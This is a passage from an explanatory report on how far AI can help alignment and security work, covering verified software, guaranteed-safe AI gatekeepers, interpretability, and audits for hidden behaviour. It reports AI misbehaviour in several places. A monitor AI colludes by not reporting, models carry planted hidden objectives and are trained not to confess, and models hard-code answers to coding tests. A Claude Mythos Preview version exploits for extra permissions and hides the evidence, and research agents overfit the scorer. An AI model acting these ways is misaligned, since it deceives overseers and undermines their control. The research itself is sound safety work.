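These cases are few, and none shows an AI system finding an important new idea in alignment theory. There may well be other cases, since a paper on debate or learning theory can rely on AI for its proofs without emphasizing it.

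### What the kernel checks, and what it can't

In Duclaux and colleagues' project, the kernel confirms that every theorem follows from ten definitions of their own and an existing library of formal logic. It doesn't check whether real AI agents resemble FairBot. A FairBot can read its opponent's code and reason about it perfectly up to some length of proof. An agent that runs on a language model usually can't see another agent's weights, and even if it could, it would have no way to prove from them what the other agent would do. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* raises this objection to program equilibrium in general and proposes a formally verified wrapper through which agents would commit to cooperating. Even DupocBot is impractical to run, because the number of possible proofs is so large, so Duclaux and colleagues prove theorems about its behavior instead of running it.

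Researchers have begun to close the gap between the theory and realistic settings by studying programs that get only partial information about their opponents. In one series of simulations with eight programs, the populations always ended in mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, and always reached full cooperation at 48%. This sharp threshold is interesting but may reveal little about language models, and the researchers agree that much remains to be done before the theory applies to realistic settings.

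The kernel's check also doesn't show whether cooperation is desirable. If one AI system monitors another, cooperation between them means that the monitor doesn't report problems. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about this case, and they cite the Hugging Face incident, in which some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

### Would better provers help?

Some alignment researchers think that an AI limited to mathematics, a narrower relative of Hubinger's STEM AI, would be of little strategic use. In their view, it would produce excellent proofs, but another group would meanwhile build a dangerous general agent, and the proofs would do nothing to stop it.

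This is a good objection to a strategy of only proving theorems, but it is much weaker against the claim that provers can help. Debate is a proposal for how to train and supervise AI systems, so a better theorem about it could change what a careful developer does, even if a reckless one ignores it. So far the objection has held up fairly well, because the results AI has helped produce are still far from any system in use. Another problem, which the objection does not cover, is that the agents that wrote Duclaux and colleagues' Lean code are general models that know a great deal about people, whereas the imagined mathematician was supposed to be safe because it knew nothing about them.

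A different argument, from 2021, was that a very good theorem prover would be close to fully general AI. If so, nobody could rely on good provers for long without facing general AI as well. AlphaProof is evidence against this, because it reached silver-medal level with a network that can't hold a conversation. Later results are more mixed, since general models have done much of the recent research mathematics. That may be because research requires broad abilities, or because AI companies have spent far more on general models than on provers. Training a strictly narrow prover with comparable resources would help settle the matter. Duclaux and colleagues also needed their agents to do more than prove given statements. They needed a large, well-organised library of code, and AlphaProof's olympiad results don't show that it could have built one.

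The most serious objection is that the hard part of alignment theory is choosing the definitions. Researchers can prove any number of facts about the arithmetic inside a neural network without learning whether the network will harm anyone.

Recent work mostly supports this objection. The argument about DupocBot and CupodBot is short because of a choice people made when they set up the proof system. One of its axioms assigns the numbers 0 and 1 to the two actions without specifying which is which. If the team had made cooperation 0 and defection 1, swapping the actions would have made a true axiom false, and the argument would have failed. The result therefore holds for their proof system but does not automatically extend to others.

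Eight years after debate was first proposed, researchers still disagree about its basic theoretical model. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people will probably come less from computing power than from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. If that is right, some of the existing theorems are about the wrong model, even if a proof checker has verified them.

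Still, provers can make it easier to choose good definitions. A definition often looks fine until someone works out its consequences, and a researcher who can do that in an afternoon instead of a month can try more definitions. Duclaux and colleagues found that some of their programs' outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be, so they ran the analysis under both assumptions. Every simulated population ended up cooperating fully under one assumption, and 95.9% did under the other. Without that check, readers could not have known how much the main result depended on the unsolved problem.

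This work cannot start until someone has written the definitions in Lean. In *lunatic at large's shortform*, the LessWrong user lunatic at large urges people who want AI to prove theorems about alignment to formalise the questions first, and notes that Lean's main library of mathematics contains almost no game theory. Only people who understand both Lean and alignment can judge whether the formalisation is done well, but it would let specialised provers and general models work on the same problems.

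## Can formal verification secure software and AI systems?

Provers have been little used in alignment theory because few of its questions have been stated precisely. Software has many more precise statements to prove, since engineers can often specify exactly which users may open a file or which messages may reach a pump. A proof that the software follows such a rule covers every possible input, including those no attacker has thought of yet.

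### A kernel and a helicopter

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides what memory and devices every other program may use. In 2009, an Australian research group completed the main proof, which shows that if its assumptions are true, the C code never does anything the specification forbids, so no input can crash the kernel or make it run an attacker's code. The proof assumes that the hardware works and that there are no mistakes in about 600 lines of assembly code or in the compiler, which translates C into machine code. *seL4: Formal verification of an OS kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that testing had found 16 defects in the C code and that work on the proof uncovered 144 more.

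From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA tested this kind of software against hackers in a programme called HACMS. Researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. On the helicopter, they used seL4 to separate the flight controls from less important programs, such as the camera software. DARPA then gave a "red team" of professional hackers six weeks to attack the system, starting with access to the camera software. They could crash that software but couldn't get from there to the flight controls.

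The researchers saved a lot of work by verifying the separation between programs and leaving most of the programs unchanged. In the trial, the red team was also free to attack the assumptions, which a proof can't test. Still, one helicopter is a small sample. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay in favour of formal methods, acknowledges that they are useful in principle but have never quite become useful in practice.

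### How much work a proof takes

The seL4 project took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). That is more than half a working day per line. At the same rate, a program of 20 million lines, about the size of a web browser, would take 58,000 person-years. CompCert, a verified C compiler that removes the need to trust an ordinary one, took six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof. Programmers also keep changing their code, and any change can break the proof.

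Much of this labour is a search for proof steps, which AI now does well. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested general models on 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and prove that it meets the specification. ARIA reports that the models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. In Dafny, an automatic solver handles most small steps, which probably explains part of the gap, but the three sets also contain different problems. On an easier Dafny test, in which the program already exists and the model only has to add the hints the verifier needs to check it, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

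Most of these programs are short, and in every case someone else wrote the specification. Larger projects give a rougher idea of what is possible. Agents used by Duclaux and colleagues wrote most of 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months, and the entire seL4 proof has roughly 200,000 lines. But C code that manipulates memory directly is harder to reason about than definitions written with proofs in mind.

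ARIA expects teams of two to four people, with about £200,000 of computing power, to build and verify a security component in six weeks. Even a team of four would spend only about half a person-year, a sixtieth of the effort behind seL4. The components may be simpler than a kernel, and nobody knows yet how many teams will succeed. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that a London start-up has raised $2.2 million from investors for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

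Making proofs easier to produce may not reduce the amount of unverified software, because AI is also making code easier to write. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the ARIA programme she directs, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that might have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

### A verified firewall

David Dalrymple, Ammann's predecessor, suggested a firewall as a first demonstration. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he points out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, but that many of these connections now run over the internet.

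Suppose a water company controls a pump this way. A firewall at the pumping station reads each message and either forwards it to the pump or drops it. A message contains a command, a counter that goes up by one each time, and a tag that only someone with the control room's secret key can compute. The firewall stores a number n, the highest counter it has forwarded so far, which starts at 0. The only permitted commands are to report the water level and to set the pump to a speed of at most 3,000 revolutions per minute. The engineers specify that for every message m,

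forward(m) ↔ valid_tag(m) ∧ permitted(m) ∧ counter(m) > n,

and that after forwarding m the firewall sets n to counter(m).

The specification must require the firewall to pass a packet if and only if the rules allow it. If it required only that every packet passed be allowed, a firewall that drops everything would meet it, just as a sorting program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only sorted output.

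The engineers can now prove that an attacker who records a message can't use it again later. They show that n is always at least as large as every counter the firewall has forwarded. This is true at the start, when the firewall has forwarded nothing. If it is true before the firewall forwards a message, then that message's counter is larger than n and therefore larger than every counter forwarded earlier. Setting n to the new counter keeps the statement true. So it holds after any number of messages, and the firewall never forwards the same counter twice.

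They also have to prove that the code follows the rule and never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, whatever bytes arrive. Testing can't establish this, since a 1,500-byte message can take 2^12,000 forms.

The proof doesn't show that 3,000 is a safe speed. If the pump breaks at 2,500, the firewall will still forward a command that breaks it. The specification records the company's policy, so someone who understands pumps has to check that policy.

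Hardware can fail as well. A faulty memory chip might change n, or the processor might execute an instruction differently than the proof assumes. Engineers can extend proofs down to the machine code and the chip, but ARIA notes that manufacturers usually describe their processors' instructions in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. Engineers would first have to translate that prose into mathematics.

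Other attacks succeed because the engineers left something out of their model. Suppose a power cut resets n to 0. An attacker can then replay last month's commands, and the firewall will forward them. The proof is still correct, but it assumes the firewall never loses power. Or the attacker might phone an employee, talk him into revealing the key, and use it to create a valid tag for any forged message.

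ARIA's claim that proofs can give defenders the advantage covers only "pure cyber" attacks, which work by sending data to a system. It excludes attacks that rely on trickery, bad configuration, tampering with suppliers or physical leaks from the hardware. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the cost, though they would let defenders concentrate on the other attacks. ARIA also plans to have a red team attack each verified component, partly because specifications can be incomplete.

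### Guaranteed safe AI

A computer can describe a message completely, but an AI system that helps run a power grid acts on physical equipment, so a proof about its actions also needs a description of that equipment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a general design for such proofs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

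Nobody knows exactly how a power grid will behave, so the world model can include a whole set W of possible descriptions. A specification might require that, for every w in W,

P_w(harm | the AI acts) − P_w(harm | it does nothing) ≤ ε,

where P_w is the probability according to w, and ε is the largest extra risk that people are willing to accept. The requirement has to hold for the worst description in the set, so nobody has to decide how likely each description is.

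A gatekeeper enforces the specification by letting through only actions that come with a valid certificate. Suppose a power line carries 80 megawatts and can safely carry 100, and according to the world model, other demand on the line can rise by at most 10 over the next hour. If an AI proposes to charge a battery at 8 megawatts, the load can reach at most 98, so the gatekeeper permits it. If the AI proposes 15, the load could reach 105, so the gatekeeper refuses. This check doesn't depend on the AI's reasons or intentions.

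But if a heatwave raises demand by 20 megawatts, the certified action puts 108 megawatts on the line. The certificate was valid, but it relied on a world model that was wrong. Ammann's thesis includes a partial remedy, monitoring whether events still fit the model. A monitor could detect that demand had risen by more than 10 megawatts and stop the charging, if it was quick enough.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

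Tegmark and Omohundro had argued for proofs in even stronger terms the year before, in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). They thought testing was not enough because an AI smarter than its testers could find a weakness they missed, whereas even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. They expected AI to make proofs practical by searching for them. AI could also extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. They also wanted hardware that runs only code with the required proof and that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it.

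Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and can't guarantee anything about the world they describe. The gap between symbols and world is small for software but huge for some of the most serious threats, such as an AI that designs a harmful molecule. Proving that a molecule is harmless would require an accurate model of the human body and data that nobody can collect on the condition of actual bodies. Dickson doubted that AI would close this gap before becoming dangerous itself. He also pointed out that a buyer can check a mathematical proof anywhere, but can check whether a machine matches the proof only by inspecting the machine, perhaps repeatedly.

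One reply is that engineers rarely need an accurate model, because they can use a cautious one. The grid operator only has to find a limit that demand won't exceed. ARIA is funding research on such models, which "over-approximate" what a system might do. But caution can make a system useless. If the operator allows for a rise of 20 megawatts instead of 10, to cover heatwaves, the worst case is already 100 megawatts before the battery draws any power, and the gatekeeper will block all charging.

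Choosing a rule that doesn't depend on the difficult facts can also help. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list requires no model of the human body. The proof covers only the list and the machine. Biologists still have to decide what belongs on the list, though, and a researcher with a new, harmless sequence has to wait for their approval.

These replies work best for a machine with a limited job, such as a synthesiser, a battery or a firewall. They work much less well for a general agent that can write to anybody about anything, because its effects depend on how people respond. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against treating proofs as the only way to control general AI, but weak against using them to protect infrastructure.

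People also have to agree on the specification. Choosing a value of ε means deciding how much risk other people will bear, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. ARIA has funded work on how the people affected could take part in such decisions.

### Proofs about neural networks

If an AI makes the decisions, it would be useful to prove properties of the AI itself. Researchers usually try to prove that a small change in a network's input can't change its answer, for example that no slight alteration to a photograph of a stop sign will make the network classify it as a speed limit sign.

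A simple method is to calculate the range of values that each neuron can take, one layer after another. These ranges can be much too wide, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose a network copies an input between 0 and 1 to two neurons and outputs the difference between them, which is always 0. Because the method uses only the range of each neuron, it calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1.

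A more exact method divides the problem into cases. A common type of neuron outputs 0 if its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive. Once a program assumes which of these each neuron does, the network becomes a simple linear formula. But a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 cases, so the program has to rule out large groups of them at once. Katz and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for networks of that size, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, although some proofs took hours.

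By the early 2020s, the best verification tools could handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, mostly to check whether tiny changes to a single picture would change its label. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Even if the tools could handle models that large, nobody knows how to write "never helps anyone plan an attack" as a formula about the numbers a model outputs.

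Ammann hopes to make progress on neural networks that control machines, where the goal is easier to state. She proposes to have AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from where it should be and gets smaller at every step. Suppose that a controller halves the error x in a grid's frequency every second. Then x² falls to a quarter of its value each second, which proves that the error approaches zero. For a realistic controller, nobody can guess a suitable formula, so researchers train a second neural network to act as the function. A checker then confirms that its value falls from every state that matters. The second network must be small enough for the checker to handle.

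### Proofs about the software around a model

Engineers can avoid the difficulty posed by the network's size by verifying the ordinary software around it. In one of several such projects that ARIA suggests, every message or command from an AI system would have to go through a fixed series of checks before it could leave. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that they catch everything harmful, because that depends on filters that nobody has verified.

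Another proposal is software that confines agents. An agent would hold unforgeable digital tokens, each of which lets it use one file, tool or network connection. An agent with a token for a private folder but none for the internet couldn't leak the folder's contents, even if a malicious document had taken control of the agent. It could leak them if it also had a token for sending email. The proof would show that the software enforces the tokens' limits, but a person would still have to choose sensibly which tokens to give each agent.

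ARIA also wants a verified proof kernel. Existing kernels are small, and mathematicians could reasonably trust them because few people tried to fool one. AI changes this, because if a model is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof, training will reinforce exploiting a bug in the kernel as much as finding a real proof. One verified kernel, Candle, already exists for a fairly simple logic. Lean's logic is richer, and nobody has yet produced a kernel for it that is both fully verified and fast enough for everyday work.

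### ARIA drops its specialised AI

ARIA's programme was supposed to build the gatekeeper. It launched in April 2024 with £59 million and a plan to prove the idea in one domain, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). The aim was to give AI the kind of safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

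The work had three tracks. The tooling track would develop a language for world models and specifications, and software to check the certificates. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for this track lists 22 theory projects, and ARIA later offered another £14.2 million to teams of software developers. The machine-learning track would develop AI that could use the tools to build models and find proofs. The applications track would test the results in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials. Nine teams received funding for this third track in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

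ARIA planned to give the whole machine-learning track to a single non-profit organisation, with a grant of £18 million. Its call for applicants, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), described a secure facility that would contain frontier AI and use it to produce "narrower AI applications with mathematical guarantees of safety". Companies and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Applications were due by 1 October 2025.

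The agency cancelled the track before choosing a winner. In the ARIA interview that November, Dalrymple said he would probably have rejected every applicant. Each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought frontier models would soon have many of the skills the track was meant to develop anyway. ARIA decided that improving the tools such models could use would do more good than investing in "specialised AI systems". The £18 million went to the tooling track.

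The gatekeeper also lost its central place, for a different reason. ARIA had wanted to show that giving people access to AI through a gatekeeper is much safer than through an all-purpose chatbot. A gatekeeper helps only if people can't get the same dangerous capabilities elsewhere, and ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that events have falsified the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk models from becoming openly available. Ammann adds that an international agreement to require gatekeepers has become less likely. Without such a requirement, reckless developers won't install them. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity.

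ARIA opened its £20 million cybersecurity call in May 2026. It planned for three to six teams to build verified components in eight-week cycles, with one week in each cycle for the red team to attack the results. The teams must publish their specifications and proofs so anyone can inspect them. By late November, the agency was backing eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is still accepting applications.

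ARIA dropped the specialised model and kept the narrow checker. This is useful evidence because the agency wanted specialised AI to work and had the money ready. But it shows only that ARIA judged the specialised model not worth buying. It does not show whether such a model could work, because nobody built one and compared it with a general one. Ammann describes the lost £18 million as money for fine-tuning, which suggests that the teams would have started from general models anyway. An £18 million project also had little chance of keeping up with companies that spend billions, and a much larger one might have fared better.

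The new plan depends on general models that other organisations build. The kernel protects ARIA against false proofs, but it can't make a model do the work. Ammann lists as open questions how much help the programme can get from models that may not be fully aligned or reliable, and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The plan may also speed up the development of those models. Dalrymple expected AI companies to train their models with ARIA's open-source tools, because a kernel is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, and he thought this would benefit both sides. But models that get better at proofs will probably get better at other kinds of reasoning too, which is a drawback for anyone who wants general AI to slow down.

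People still have to decide whether a specification captures what they want. Ammann expects this to become the critical step as proofs become easy to produce, and part of the tooling track aims to help, for example by showing people surprising cases that a specification permits. For the water company, a good tool would prompt users to consider what happens to n when the power goes out.

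## Can interpretability assistants show what a model is doing?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, so interpretability researchers pursue the less strict goal of working out what the numbers inside a model represent. They hope to notice, for example, when a model is about to invent a result, even if its answer gives no sign of this.

For each word a model processes, every layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. The obvious unit to study is the single neuron, which produces one number, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and then turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

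z = f(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d).

The functions f and g are simple and fixed. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b so that ĥ comes close to h while almost every entry of z is zero. Researchers call the entries of z "features", and many features match something a person can name.

An autoencoder for a large model can have millions of features. Labeling a million of them at five minutes each would take one person about 40 working years, so researchers want AI to label them.

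### Labelling a feature

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from the description alone, and OpenAI scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activity. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting.

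Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper pipeline for describing autoencoder features. They ran the model under study on 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave 40 short passages, with the active words marked, to a general model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it for a description. One feature was active on phrases such as "circle back", "retreat" and "return". Llama described it as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

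Next, a scoring model used the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. A simple program compared these predictions with the recorded activity. The passages included many that did not activate the feature, because a good description should also rule out such passages.

Finally, the team tested cause and effect for some features. They forced a feature to be active while the model was writing, and asked whether the resulting text made a description of the feature's effect more likely than ordinary text did. The score is the average of

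log P(description | text with the feature forced on) − log P(description | ordinary text),

where the scoring model supplies the probabilities. This test explained some features that the prediction test could not. One feature made the model write words about reputation, but had no simple pattern in the text that activated it.

The autoencoder is strictly narrow, since it can only break up activations from one part of one model. The proposer is a general model because a feature could concern almost anything. Narrower substitutes exist, but they are worse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used a method that needs much less compute and describes features as short word patterns with gaps, which might capture a stock phrase but not sarcasm. Paulo and colleagues tried a small text-matching model as the scorer, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings,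 compared with 0.69 for their best method, which used a general model.

The general model doesn't have to be especially powerful, though. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama, and both were similar to human ones. The team estimates that generating a million descriptions costs about $200, while checking them by scoring each on 100 passages costs almost $6,000. In mathematics, by contrast, checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one.

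### Agents that test their own guesses

A labeller that only reads examples may identify the wrong pattern. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier responds most strongly to pictures of dogs on grass. Someone has to test it with a picture of a dog on a beach to learn whether it responds to the dog or the grass.

MAIA, an agent that Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, can run this kind of experiment. It writes short programs that fetch the images a neuron responds to most, generate or edit other images, and measure the response. It then revises its hypothesis and tries again. *AnyBottle*, a 2026 project that used a version of MAIA, told its agent to conclude after 25 rounds. MAIA's measuring tools and image generator are narrow. However, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), which describes a successor to MAIA, reports that the part that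 decides what to try next was originally a general GPT-4 model with vision.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, describe activations in ordinary English instead of listing features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

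No part of this method is strictly narrow, but it doesn't require a more powerful model than the one under study. Its most convincing success came during the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language, and the method's descriptions kept mentioning a user whose first language was "really" something else. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They could confirm the fault by reading the data, so they didn't have to trust the descriptions.

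The descriptions also contain false details, such as the wrong king from the right dynasty. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims about the input does not fall as training continues. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced this rate by having another general model reward true claims and penalise false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

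### Finding a planted flaw

Researchers can test an auditing tool by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the auditor finds it. In a 2025 experiment, three of four teams of human auditors discovered that a model had a hidden objective. Anthropic then built agents to do similar work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of them, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

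Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model with a fixed set of tools. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

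With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote the beginnings of many different texts, the model under study continued them outside its usual chat format, and the investigator read the results. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Another tool altered the models' activations to make the models more honest, but success fell to 22.3%, partly because the models claimed faults they did not have.

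Interpretability did help with some targets. In one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The features pointed to AI governance, so the investigator asked about it. But with models that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the answers, the autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, and the investigator still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The narrow tool had found a useful clue, but the general model failed to form the right hypothesis from it. A stronger model might do better, which gives some support to Pachocki's view that safety research needs more capable AI.

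Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report better results from examining a model's internals. Agents that used natural language autoencoders found the root cause of a flaw planted in a model more often than agents without them, and could do so without seeing the data that had caused it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that depends less on the investigator's skill. A small amount of extra training on a fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour even if nobody knows what triggers it. Nobody has yet properly compared the method with other auditing methods.

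### Can a description be accurate and still mislead?

The main objection to all this is that a description can predict when a feature is active without explaining what the model does. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed how easily a wrong description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five passages on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is

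1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

So more than 99% of the time, nothing in the test would reveal that half the label is wrong.

The team checked 300 of OpenAI's highest-scoring labels against examples chosen to expose such mistakes. The neurons responded to only 64% of the examples that their labels covered, and the labels covered only half of the examples that the neurons responded to. The team also swapped neurons' values between inputs to see whether the model's answers changed as the labels implied, and found no evidence that they did. This is partly because single neurons are poor units to label, and Paulo and colleagues found that autoencoder features score much higher. But any score based on prediction alone still has the logical problem.

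*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) extends the objection to the newer method. A paragraph describing an activation may contain enough information to reconstruct it and still be wrong about what it does. Bazzani and Mossing's experiments on a small model, Qwen3-8B, support this. As training went on, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about the model's mathematical reasoning and about when a text was written.

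Intervention tests provide the best reply. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". They replaced it with a feature for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the answer probably would not have changed that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a rhyming couplet. Their description of an activation suggested that Opus 4.6 would end the next line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned it back into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The ending changed as intended about half the time.

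These tests show that a state affects the output, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but they don't always show that the description of the state is right. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a state that Anthropic interprets as the model's belief that it is being tested. A state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would respond to the same interventions. An auditor may not need to know which description is right, since either way the model's good behaviour in the test might not carry over to real use. The accuracy of a description matters more when it is about motives. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. That motive is much harder to check than the clean-up itself, which is visible in the transcript.

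Interventions are also slow, because researchers have to design them for particular prompts, and they can only test features that somebody has found. In one autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues studied, 15% of the features were never active in 10 million tokens of text. Longer passages reduced this to 5%, but an auditor looking for sabotage would want to see the features that respond to rare triggers. The natural language autoencoder also has gaps, since the standard version reads only one layer. Bazzani and Mossing tested it on models trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, it revealed the secret more reliably when they gave it an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. Reading many layers at once helped, but nobody can confirm that nothing else is missing.

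### A source of leads, not a certificate

Certifying a model would require showing that it has no dangerous hidden behaviour, and current tools miss too much for that. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having such a behaviour, and an auditor would find it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. For the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22%, which would lower the chance only to 8%. Assuming no false alarms is also generous, because every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark could not measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model.

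*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but five models is a very small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than accidental ones, because deliberate training on one behaviour tends to leave clear traces.

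A certificate would also have to cover situations that have not yet come up. Bazzani and Mossing tried to tell from the descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which means working out what the model would have done without the hint. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped. They cite another team's finding that several interpretability methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

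The tools are much more useful when they find something, because the finding can be checked. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model cheats on programming tests can give it some and read the code it writes. Once researchers know what to watch for, a strictly narrow system can sometimes do the monitoring. One such system is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic found that probes could detect when models with a planted backdoor were about to behave dangerously, although a probe can detect only what its designers chose to look for.

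## How much alignment research can be automated, and does it take general agents?

After an auditor finds a flaw in a model, removing it usually takes many rounds of reading earlier work, writing code, training the model and measuring the result. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and on its fellowship programme twice had AI agents carry out this whole process, and both times the agents outscored human researchers. However, both problems could be scored automatically, which is not true of much of alignment research.

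### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them on tasks that people can't judge well. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied an analogous problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A weak model stands in for the human and labels the training data, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. If the stronger model only imitates the labels, it ends up as bad as the weak one. But it can do better if the labels bring out knowledge it already has.

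The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents shared results and code, and could send predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked.

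Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could score their methods an unlimited number of times and so fit them to the test.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried the two most promising methods on new kinds of data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the better one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, still twice the best human result there. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. When the team tried one of the agents' better ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. They tested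 only one idea and suspect that their way of drawing out the model's preferences was too crude. Still, the result fits their broader finding that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they work with.

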